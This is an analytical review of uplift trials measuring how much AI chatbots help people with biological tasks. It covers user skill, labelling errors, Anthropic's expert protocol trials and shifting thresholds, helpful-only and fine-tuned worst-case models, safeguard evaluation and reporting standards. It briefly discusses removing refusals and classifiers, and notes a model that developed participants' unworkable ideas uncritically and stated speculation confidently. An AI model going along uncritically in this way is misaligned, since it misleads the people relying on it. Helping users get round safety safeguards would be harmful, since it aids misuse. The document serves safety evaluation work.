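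Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI's benefit comes more from correcting errors than from explanations. They estimate that AI raised the share of notes describing the correction of a major error by 37 percentage points, with a very wide interval (6 to 67). Some other estimates from the same analysis look strange. For example, they estimate that AI raised the share of notes expressing a sense of being overwhelmed by 39.5 points, yet that label applied to 10.4% of participants with AI and 20.6% of those without it. The researchers warn against comparing the raw percentages, and adjusting for differences between questions and people can change a result. But here the adjustment turns a fall into a large rise, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, and the estimate for error correction may too.

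It is also hard to tell what explains the link between deference and better scores. The paper describes participants as highly but not completely deferential, and none of the 21 labels measures deference. The closest label is asking for a direct answer, but a participant can ask for an answer and then reject it. To measure deference, researchers would have to compare the model's answer with the one the participant submitted. The trial's software recorded participants' queries, so this may be possible for many of the questions.

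### Fluent users in ordinary conversations

Potts and Sudhof studied habits on a much larger scale, in about 27,000 conversations between the public and ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated the user's fluency with AI in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. Models also rated the difficulty of the task and checked for signs that the conversation had failed.

The rating model classified 93% of the most fluent users' conversations as step-by-step work, in which users refined their requests and questioned the chatbot's replies. It classified under 1% of the least fluent users' conversations this way, and those users tended to accept whatever they got. Yet 64% of the most fluent users' conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least fluent. The most fluent users also took on harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale against 1.5. After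 adjusting for difficulty and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that greater fluency was associated with more success.

They also argue that fluent users' failures are easier to see. When conversations with the most fluent users failed, 59% had only visible failures, such as the user objecting to an answer, compared with 12% for the least fluent. But 64% of the most fluent users' conversations failed, compared with 24% for the least fluent. About 26% of all the most fluent users' conversations therefore had at least one failure that went unnoticed (41% of 64%), slightly more than the 21% for the least fluent (88% of 24%). The fluent users' harder tasks could explain this, but the figures don't show that they are misled less often.

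These results are also partly circular. The rating model judged fluency from the same conversations that other models checked for failures. A user who objects to a wrong answer looks more fluent and also makes the failure easier to see, so the two measures would be linked even if fluency had no other effect. A conversation counted as a success if the models found no sign of failure, and nobody asked the users whether they had got what they needed.

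The study suggests that a researcher who counts failed exchanges in the chats from an uplift trial could mistake the best users for the worst. A conversation full of corrections and complaints may come from a skilled user with a hard problem, and a short, polite one may come from a novice who accepted a wrong answer.

### Asking for the answer or thinking aloud

Board-game research by Li and colleagues suggests that the best way to use a chatbot depends on what the researchers measure afterwards. In their second study, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with an AI assistant and then two similar games without it. Another 100 people played all three without AI. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best next move at every turn so that differences in its accuracy would not affect the results. It could tell players the move if they asked.

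The researchers recorded how often each player asked for the next move and how often they thought aloud, for example by explaining why they were considering a square. The table shows how these habits correlated with players' scores.

| Habit while using the assistant | Score in the game with AI | Score in later games without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the next move | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |

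People who asked for the move did better while they had help and worse once they lost it. In an uplift trial that scores written answers, asking for the answer would raise scores, at least where the model is usually right. This fits what Zhang's team reported, that participants who deferred more scored better. Thinking aloud may matter more in a laboratory, where people have to learn to do the physical work themselves, but nobody has tested this.

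These correlations don't show that either habit caused the results. People who think aloud may be more interested in the puzzle. Li and colleagues partly accounted for ability by having everyone make the first move before the assistant was available. The quality of that move, the player's confidence in it and their self-rated skill at the game were unrelated to thinking aloud. The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out a general tendency to engage with the game as the explanation.

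### Errors when models label the logs

All three studies of what people wrote used language models to label the messages, because reading thousands by hand takes too long. The labels are more reliable for some behaviours than others, since it is much easier to recognise a question like "what should I do now?" than to decide whether a remark counts as reasoning. When Li and colleagues compared their models' labels with a person's on 150 messages, agreement was 0.94 for asking for a solution but only 0.62 for thinking aloud, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

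Labelling errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants check the AI's answers, and a model used to label behaviour catches 9 of them but also wrongly labels 9 of the 90 who don't. The labels would show 18% of participants checking answers, and half of those labels would be wrong. If the labelling model made more mistakes with long texts, the AI group could seem to check, reason or complain more just because its notes were longer.

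Zhang and colleagues hid from their labelling models which condition each note came from, but many notes mention Claude or Gemini by name, so the models could often have guessed. Some labels also can't mean what their names suggest, as the refusal label in the control group showed. Researchers can catch such problems by having people label a random sample and reporting their agreement with the models separately for each behaviour and group.

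### Experiments that could show cause

Researchers have to change a habit at random to find out whether it helps. Li and colleagues did this for part of the question without recruiting anyone new. They rewrote real messages from players and sent both versions to the assistant, with the same board and conversation so far. Rewriting a message as a request for the next move made the assistant more likely to give a direct answer, while rewriting it as a question about the previous move made the assistant more likely to describe the board. The same happened with all four models they tried.

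This method takes little effort and could work with questions from a laboratory trial. Researchers could add a missing detail to a novice's question and see whether the model stops giving a wrong DNA sequence. But this would show only how a message affects the model's reply, not whether the person would have understood the better reply and acted on it.

To learn whether a habit improves results, researchers need to randomise something that participants experience, such as coaching, the interface or a reminder. Suppose they remind a random half of the AI group to photograph their cells. In the reminded half, 80% of people send at least one photograph and 71% succeed at cell culture, compared with 60% and 69% in the other half. If the reminder helped only by getting more people to send photographs, the extra 20% who sent them account for the whole 2-point gain, so photographs raised their chance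 of success by 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points.

A trial would need more than 8,000 people in each group to detect a 2-point difference reliably. Disabling photographs for a random half of participants would create a bigger difference in use, with 60% of one group sending photographs and none of the other. If photographs again added 10 points to the success rate of the people who sent them, the two groups' success rates would differ by 6 points. Detecting that would still take about 1,000 people in each group, far more than any laboratory trial has had.

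Written tasks are much better suited to such experiments, because each person can answer many questions and researchers can randomise each question separately. Researchers could test the claim about deference by telling participants, on a random half of the questions, that the model usually scores higher than people who use it. On the molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25% and the best model scored 49%. If the advice closed half of that gap, about 230 answers with the advice and 230 without it would usually be enough to detect the improvement, though somewhat more would be needed if a few people supplied most of the answers.

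## How much more could a skilled malicious user gain than study participants did?

Nobody has directly measured how much uplift a very good user could get from a model. The closest evidence comes from small trials with trained biologists, expert testers, and models working alone. Righetti writes in his post for METR that researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

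### Why trials may understate the danger

Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their participants had only a short course in using AI and couldn't ask anyone else for help. A determined attacker could practise for months, find a knowledgeable helper, and connect the model to specialised software that the trial didn't provide.

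Averages can also hide large gains among the few people who add most to the risk. Suppose 100 people attempt something harmful, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Then all of them get access to a model, but only five can use it well, and those five people's chances rise to 5%. The average success rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small for a trial to detect, but the chance that at least one person succeeds rises to about 30%.

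A trial may not include anyone like those five. If one person in 100 is an exceptionally good user, there is a 46% chance that an AI group of 77, the size of the one in the laboratory trial, has none.

This argument depends on the same person being both malicious and skilled with AI. If very few people want to cause mass harm, there may be no exceptional AI users among them. But a group needs only one member who is good with the model, and it can recruit that person.

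### Why trials may overstate it

Malicious users may ask vague questions and accept wrong answers just as study volunteers do, because wanting to cause harm doesn't make anyone good at using a chatbot. They also have to hide what they are doing, which makes it harder to ask for help, buy supplies or describe the problem honestly to a chatbot, since the model might refuse or the company might close their account.

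Study participants also receive a lot of practical help unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, ready-made DNA fragments and a sequencing service that returned results within a day. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and never asked participants to combine the steps into one project. They caution that their results don't show that participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed the whole project alone.

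These omissions make success look easier than it would be, but they don't necessarily make the uplift look larger. Take a project with two stages, where the trial covers only the second:

| | Getting a laboratory and materials | Laboratory work | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI helps only with laboratory work | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| AI helps with both | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

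A trial of the laboratory work alone would find a gain of 5 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2. For the whole project, the gain is at most 1 point, so the trial would greatly overstate the increase in successful projects. But the risk ratio is still 2 if AI doesn't help with the first stage, and 3 if it does. People who disagree about whether trials overstate or understate the danger may therefore both be right, if one side means how often attackers succeed and the other means how much AI multiplies their chances.

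Past attackers also had more training than the novices in these trials. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, although its biological attacks failed. The FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Novices far outnumber experts, so a small risk from each novice could still add up. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, a country of 100 million has about 100 such people, while its 50,000 biologists with doctorates most likely include none. But an expert needs much less help to become dangerous, so uplift among experts could matter earlier in AI progress. By the time novices succeed in a trial, models may have been giving dangerous help to trained people for a while.

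### Trials with trained biologists

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now because these trials will be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure.

Most of the recent evidence comes from one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed a trial only for Anthropic and none for the six other developers, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (It evidently didn't count OpenAI's 2024 study.)

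#### Writing a protocol for a difficult virus

Anthropic has repeated one trial with several models. Biologists with doctorates write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with, but they don't carry it out. They use helpful-only versions of the models, so refusals shouldn't hold them back. Graders score the protocol and check it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

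| Model used | Average score (out of 1) | Average critical failures (out of 18) | Score relative to internet-only group | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 1.97 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 | – | 3 |

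Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an uplift of 1.97. The company had decided beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. The published figures imply that the internet-only group scored about 0.34, so the AI group needed more than about 0.68 to cross that threshold, and it scored 0.668. With about ten people in each group, this result is too close to the threshold to tell whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

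Comparison with earlier models is harder because people had four days with Opus 4.5 and only two with Opus 4, and the internet-only group also did better with the extra time. Anthropic therefore compared each AI group with the internet-only group from the same trial. If it had compared the Opus 4.5 group with the earlier internet-only group, which scored about 0.27, the ratio of their scores would have been 2.4.

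Three months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 without explaining the change. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.8.

People using Opus 4.6 also did worse than those using Opus 4.5, although the newer model was about as good or better on most of Anthropic's biology tests. Anthropic suggests that the shorter trial, three days instead of four, may explain some of this, but participants had 16 hours of working time in both trials, so the difference in days may not have mattered much. Chance is a plausible explanation for the gap. If protocols typically differ by about two critical failures from one person to the next, a difference of one between two groups of ten is not unusual. The Opus 4.5 group may also have happened to include people who were better at using AI.

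In results published in April 2026, Anthropic compared 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview with ten using Opus 4.6 and six using only the internet. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but nobody wrote one without a critical failure. The best protocol had two such failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

#### A threshold that moved

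Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as a warning sign. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 because it thought the lower figure better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into physical work. Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6 critical failures, which is above both thresholds, but Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3, which would have been a warning sign under the old one.

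A strict threshold makes sense because even one critical failure ruins the procedure. But changing the threshold after results had begun to approach it loses some of the benefit of setting it beforehand. The change probably had little practical effect, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview strong protections against helping with known biological weapons anyway.

A bigger problem is that the threshold applies to the group's average. At an average of 1.8, each of the 18 possible failures occurs in 10% of protocols. If the failures were unrelated, about 15% of protocols would have none of them (0.9¹⁸). At an average of 4.3, about 0.7% would. People differ in ability, so failures will be concentrated in the weaker protocols, and the best users could write flawless ones while the average is still well above 1.8. A developer worried about the best users would do better to set a limit on how many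 protocols have no critical failures.

#### Planning and creative tasks

In its other trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic did look at the best result. Ten biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. They could use the model with web search and extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons for longer before answering. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders had judged that the model substantially improved it and that it could credibly be carried out.

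No plan met this standard, and the graders considered the results consistent with earlier models. But a trial of ten people offers little reassurance. If one biologist in 20 could produce such a plan with the model's help, a group of ten would include no such biologist 60% of the time. Anthropic also doesn't describe a control group, so the uplift in this trial is the graders' opinion of how much the model contributed, not a measured difference between groups.

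The graders noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out problems with it. A participant more skilled with AI might have asked the model to look for flaws before developing the idea. That might not have worked, because expert testers found that the model presented speculative predictions as confidently as established steps.

An earlier trial, reported with Opus 4.6, gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Scores didn't differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

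Together, these trials provide fairly good evidence that models help trained biologists with written work. They provide much less evidence about whether the participants' plans would work, because nobody tried to carry them out. Anthropic acknowledged when reporting on Opus 4.5 that the quality of a written protocol may be only weakly related to success in a laboratory.

Anthropic's judgments have since become more cautious. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, encourages Anthropic to run larger evaluations with people and to have others assess the risk independently.

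### Expertise in biology and skill with AI

A biologist with a doctorate may hardly ever use chatbots. Anthropic describes the qualifications of participants in its expert trials but not their experience with AI, so the results could reflect either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic found participants for its earlier planning trial through Sepal AI and Mercor, two companies that supply contractors for AI work. People who sign up with such companies may be better at using AI than most people with the same education.

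The two kinds of skill can easily be confused. The radio trial could recruit electronics engineers as well as novices, with these results:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot, unskilled with AI | Chatbot, skilled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% succeed | 23% succeed | 50% succeed |
| Engineers | 60% succeed | 68% succeed | 85% succeed |

Among people who are unskilled with AI, engineers gain more from a chatbot than novices do (8 percentage points against 3). But if the engineers happened to be unskilled with AI and the novices skilled, the trial would measure a gain of 8 points for engineers and 30 for novices, and readers might wrongly conclude that expertise in electronics makes a chatbot less useful. OpenAI's 2024 study had a similar problem, because its students used language models far more than its experts did.

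The table also shows why the people with the largest uplift aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Skilled novices gain 30 points and skilled engineers gain 25, but the engineers end up with a much higher success rate. Someone deciding whom to worry about needs to know both the uplift and the final success rate.

Knowledge of biology should help people use a model in some ways because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Yet several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply be worse at spotting a model's mistakes outside their own field. Both could be true, since a person can learn a lot from a model in an unfamiliar field and still miss some of its errors.

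Comparisons between Anthropic's tests suggest that specialised knowledge matters more than a general biology degree. No biologist in the scenario trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while the company says that experts in other tests, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, consistently put together largely feasible scenarios. These experts judged the plans themselves, and Anthropic didn't randomly assign anyone to use the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from the model.

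### Ways to estimate the available uplift

#### Looking at the best participants

Researchers can compare the most successful people in the AI group with the most successful in the control group. In the laboratory trial, four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, so the best AI users had no visible advantage over the best in the control group. This is weak evidence against a large uplift for skilled users, since the AI group may not have included any exceptional users.

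Unequal group sizes distort this comparison, as they did in the Hack The Box competition. In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, 12 people had the model and six had only the internet. Even if the model had made no difference, there would have been a two-in-three chance that the best protocol came from the AI group.

The top scorer in a trial is usually lucky as well as skilled, and might score lower on a second attempt. Researchers can check for this by inviting the top participants from both groups to do another task. If the AI users stay ahead on the new task, their skill explains the lead better than luck does.

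#### Using expert operators

Developers can also ask specialists to get as much as possible from a model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

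This approach avoids the problem of participants who don't know what to ask, but it doesn't compare experts using the model with the same experts working alone. Experts may credit a model for a good plan that came mostly from their own knowledge, or may dismiss help that would be new to anyone less experienced. They may also be bad at using AI, in which case their ratings are too low.

A trial with skilled AI users who are new to biology would better estimate what a novice could gain after a lot of practice with AI. The estimate would still be too low for someone who also has biological training or expert helpers.

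#### Testing the model alone

In the virus protocol trial, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times as an agent, with more tools than the participants had. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, while the biologists using the model averaged 4.3. The typical biologist therefore seems to have added little to what the model could do alone.

The model working alone did about as well as the average participant but worse than the best one. Every agent run had at least three critical failures, while the best human protocol had two. With only five runs and 12 people, the difference could be luck, but it is a reason not to treat the model's solo score as the most a user could achieve.

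Automated tests can also give too high an estimate, because an average score can be high despite a single mistake that would ruin the whole attempt. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, both above the company's mark for notable capability (0.80). Yet everyone who used it in the protocol trial had at least one critical failure.

#### Preparing a worst-case model

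Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily show the most that someone who has its weights could get from it, because they could also fine-tune it, or train it further on material from the subject they care about. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues when they distinguish their own result from worst-case risk. In a worst-case test with fine-tuning, researchers do this extra training themselves and then measure the model's abilities.

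Such a test is most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, because that decision can't be reversed. It is much less relevant to someone who can use the model only through a company's website. It may underestimate the worst case if attackers later find better data or training methods. Careless fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other skills the task requires.

Testing the modified model alone also doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes it more helpful to people. To find out, researchers would have to let participants use the modified model, with the necessary security precautions.

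#### Combining worst-case assumptions

Estimates become hard to interpret when researchers make several pessimistic assumptions at once. If one attacker in ten is excellent with AI, one in ten can fine-tune a model and one in ten has a good laboratory, and these advantages are unrelated, only one in 1,000 has all three. The real share is probably higher, because a well-funded group can acquire all three together. An upper estimate is most informative when researchers specify what kind of attacker it applies to and how common they think such attackers are.

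On written virology tasks, the evidence suggests that a very good user can do noticeably better than the average participant. The best-performing biologist with Mythos Preview had about half the average number of critical failures, though some of that difference was probably luck. No comparable figure exists for laboratory work because no published trial has tested people chosen for their skill with AI.

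### What misuse by real users can show

Developers also learn about malicious users by investigating suspicious accounts, and some publish reports on what they find. These investigations provide the only direct evidence of how such people use models, including whether they ask good questions, check the answers or give up after a refusal. They can't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without the model.

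The cases that developers find probably make malicious users look less skilled than they are. Suppose 100 people misuse a chatbot, and ten are highly skilled. If the developer catches half of the unskilled users but only one of the skilled ones, it will find 46 people, of whom about 2% are skilled, compared with 10% of the whole group. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers won't appear in the developer's records.

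Evidence from real use also tends to lag behind the most capable models. Anthropic uses information about misuse, and about weaknesses it pays outsiders to find, to check whether its classifiers are working. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it planned to base these checks on its generally available models.

If developers have found no serious biological misuse, that is somewhat reassuring about ordinary users but is weak evidence about a rare, careful one. Researchers could learn more by comparing the conversations of people caught misusing a model with those of trial participants. If the malicious users asked equally vague questions and missed the same errors, researchers would have some reason to think that ordinary volunteers can stand in for them, or at least for the ones who get caught.

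## Which set-up suits which question, and what should a trial report?

Researchers need to decide which question a trial should answer before they choose its set-up. A trial that gives ordinary volunteers the public version of a chatbot can't show what a skilled attacker could do with an unprotected one. That question calls for trained people and an unprotected model, but such a trial can't show what the public gets. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends starting from an explicit threat model (a description of who might cause harm and how) and using it to define uplift.

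Three questions matter most for decisions about releasing a model:

| Question | Model version | Tools | Training | Participants | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could the public do with the released product? | Released version, safeguards on | Those that come with the product | None beyond what ordinary users get | People with the public's range of AI skill | What happens if safeguards fail or users improve |
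| What could the model enable without protections? | Helpful-only version | The best available, including agents | Thorough | People already good with AI | How many real users would get this much help |
| How much does a safeguard reduce the benefit? | Same model, safeguard on or off | Same in every group | Same in every group | People like those the safeguard should stop | Whether it will still work once people find new ways around it |

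### The released product

A trial of the released product needs participants with the public's mix of AI skill, including people who use chatbots badly. Selecting or training participants, two of the ways Paskov and colleagues list for dealing with differences in skill, would change that mix. Randomising separately within each level of skill keeps it and lets researchers report the uplift at each level.

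Companies could sometimes answer this question without recruiting anyone. One practitioner pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that developers often release a product in phases because they can't serve everyone at once. If a company chose the early users at random, it could compare them with people still waiting. This would work well for programming, where a company may be able to see the finished work, but badly for misuse, because a company can't see whether its users have learned to grow cells.

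The control group's tools also depend on the question. To measure the total effect of AI, the control group should have no AI. This is now hard to arrange because search engines include AI and chatbots write some web pages. McCaslin and colleagues mention that some researchers try to limit participants to the online resources of 2023. To measure what a new model adds to what people already have, the control group should have today's tools, including older models.

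Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large but gradual change. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each year's model adds 5 percentage points to the previous year's success rate, four yearly trials would each show an uplift of 5 points while the success rate rises by 20. Reporting the success rates as well as the differences makes the total rise visible.

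### The model without protections

When the aim is to get as much as possible out of the model, researchers should select and train participants and give them every useful tool. McCaslin and colleagues suggest, for example, that people at a laboratory bench might benefit from sending the model live video of their work. They also recommend paying participants enough to make them about as motivated as a determined attacker, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses also give people a reason to cheat, so researchers then need to monitor both groups more closely.

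Practical limits often decide who takes part. A company may use its own employees, or admit only people with a security clearance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with clearances may know more about the subject. Using these participants would badly distort a trial of what the public can do. It matters less in a trial of what the model could enable, because the aim there is a high estimate anyway, as long as the researchers report who took part.

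Even a well-run trial of this kind covers only one route to a harmful result, and a practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that planning an attack on paper was a good stand-in for carrying one out, although paper tasks are cheaper and give participants more freedom in how they proceed.

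### The effect of a safeguard

To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers have to randomly assign participants to work with or without it and keep everything else the same. They should compare how well people do the task, not how many refusals they get, because a safeguard can also work by making the model give harmless but unhelpful answers. If a trial removes refusal training and classifiers together, it will measure their combined effect but not the effect of each.

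The main difficulty is that harmless substitute tasks rarely trigger safeguards. A developer could set its classifier to treat the substitute subject as forbidden during the trial, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that wouldn't discuss aerials. The classifier might be better or worse at recognising that subject than a dangerous one, so the developer would need to check its accuracy on both.

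### A trial with a control group and four AI groups

Researchers can answer all three questions in one trial if they vary both the safeguards and the training. Suppose they make the radio task harder, so that only 10% of the group with the internet alone succeeds. They randomly assign the other participants to a chatbot with its safeguards on or off, and to a course in using AI or no course. The participants are otherwise alike, and the course includes nothing about radios.

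| Group | Success rate | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Control (internet only) | 10% | – |
| Safeguards on, untrained | 14% | 4 points |
| Safeguards on, trained | 18% | 8 points |
| Safeguards off, untrained | 16% | 6 points |
| Safeguards off, trained | 30% | 20 points |

Training raises the success rate by 4 points with safeguards on (18 − 14) and by 14 points with them off (30 − 16). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 10 points. Removing the safeguards adds 2 points for untrained people and 12 for trained people, which gives the same difference. In this example, training helps most when the model answers the better questions that people have learned to ask, and the safeguards mainly limit people who know how to use the model.

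A trial with only two of these groups would miss this, and which conclusion it reached would depend on the pair:

- The control group and the untrained group with safeguards on differ by 4 points, so the model looks nearly harmless.
- The control group and the trained group with safeguards off differ by 20 points, so the model looks dangerous, but nobody can tell how much of that the public could get.
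- The two untrained AI groups differ by 2 points, so the safeguards look almost useless.
- The two AI groups with safeguards on differ by 4 points, so training looks unimportant.

Changing one thing at a time wouldn't be enough either. A team that started from the public product and tested training and safeguards separately would add 4 points for the product, 4 for training and 2 for removing the safeguards. It would predict an uplift of 10 points for trained people using a model without safeguards, when the true figure is 20.

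The uplifts of 8 and 20 points combine the effects of the chatbot and the course, because the control group didn't take the course. If the course also made people try harder, adding 2 points in both trained groups, the interaction would still be 10 points, because the extra points cancel out. A second control group that took the course would separate the two effects.

#### The cost in participants

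The design needs many participants. The table shows roughly how many each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference | Size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off and trained, against control | 20 points | 60 |
| Safeguards off against on, among trained people | 12 points | 195 |
| Interaction of training and safeguards | 10 points | 480 |
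| Safeguards on and untrained, against control | 4 points | 1,030 |

Detecting the interaction would therefore take about 2,400 people across the five groups, or about 4,100 with the stricter significance threshold proposed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants. The largest laboratory trial had 153. With that many people divided among the five groups, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 28 points.

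*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends close observation instead, partly because regulators and designers don't currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one clear answer. Anthropic, however, has set numerical thresholds for its own trials and used the results when deciding on protections. Even so, if the budget is small, it is better to observe a few people carefully than to run five groups too small to compare.

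Researchers could save money by starting with only the control group and the trained group with safeguards off, which needs about 120 people in this example. If a larger trial of these two groups found an uplift close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, the other set-ups would probably show little uplift too. If the uplift were large, the researchers could then run the other groups. They should also randomly assign some of the new participants to the original two groups, in case later recruits are better at using AI.

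### STREAM's guidance on AI use

The STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for benchmark tests. It has only preliminary guidance for uplift trials, in Appendix B, based on interviews with several people who had run them. The appendix describes how participants' use of AI can distort a result, but it doesn't recommend a set-up.

The interviewees had seen both underuse and overuse. Underuse means people get less from the model than they could, for instance because they don't know it accepts photographs. Overuse means people rely on the model when something else would serve them better, for instance because they forget they can search the web. Researchers can look for both in records of what participants did. In a trial of the released product, underuse is part of the result, so researchers should not correct it. In a trial of what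 the model could enable, they should look for underuse in a pilot and correct it through training before the main trial.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups in using AI, but this isn't one of their formal recommendations. On the use of AI, they formally recommend only that researchers disclose:

- what training in AI participants received
- how much experience with AI they already had
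- which models the AI group could use
- whether the safeguards were on
- what additional tools or scaffolding the group had.

This seems a sensible minimum, because no single set-up suits every question. Disclosure is especially important when a developer compares its result with a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and their invented example includes an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. Such a number means little unless the set-up is also reported. In the five-group trial, the same model produced uplifts of 4, 6, 8 and 20 points, depending on the set-up. If its developer had set a threshold of 15 points, the model would have fallen below it in three of the four set-ups.

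*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a one-sentence template for reporting a result, covering the population, the kind of AI access, the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison and the time period. For the largest uplift in the example, with 480 people in each group, the sentence would be: "Among adults new to electronics, ten hours with an unprotected chatbot, after a course in using AI, raised the share who built a working radio by 20 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 25), compared with people who had only the internet and no course." This wording makes it clear that the AI group had two advantages, the chatbot and the course.

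Some details of a biological trial may be too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share these details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The danger is a good reason to withhold parts of a task or scoring guide, but hardly a reason to withhold how many hours of AI training participants had.

STREAM doesn't seem to have been updated to cover uplift trials fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) still describes version 1 as current. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) describes STREAM as excluding such trials, which is slightly too strong given STREAM's appendix. That paper's 33 guidelines are much more detailed, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

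### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 entry on Anthropic's planning trial, the only uplift trial it listed, reports the group sizes, time limit, source of participants, graders and removal of safeguards. It doesn't mention training or earlier experience with AI, so it covers only part of what STREAM recommends. The entry is a short summary, and Anthropic may have recorded more. But McCaslin and colleagues mention the same trial when they warn that such a test may be worth less if outsiders can't examine its methods.

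Practitioners had the same complaint that summer. One told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something in depth. Three of the 16 studies discussed in those interviews were unlikely ever to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

Benchmark test reports, which STREAM was written to improve, were also uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares spring 2025 reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and finds that each included useful details the others left out.

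Anthropic's 2026 reports give more detail on some parts of the set-up. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that results are generally for the released version, but many tests of dangerous capabilities use whichever version scored highest. Readers of an uplift trial need to know which version the participants had. Anthropic's accounts of its virus protocol trials specify that the models were helpful-only, but not how much experience the participants had with AI.

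Outside testers can also leave it partly unclear which safeguards were active. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that it had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It states that the filters on biological content were off, but not whether the versions had refusal training, which could have lowered their scores. SecureBio tested the model itself rather than people using it. Eight days would have been enough for a short written trial with people, but not for a laboratory trial.

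Experience with AI is probably the easiest gap to close. Developers could measure it before assigning people to groups, and publish the measurements for each group. With only ten people in a group, these measurements couldn't show whether skilled users gained more, but they would show whether one group happened to include most of the skilled users.
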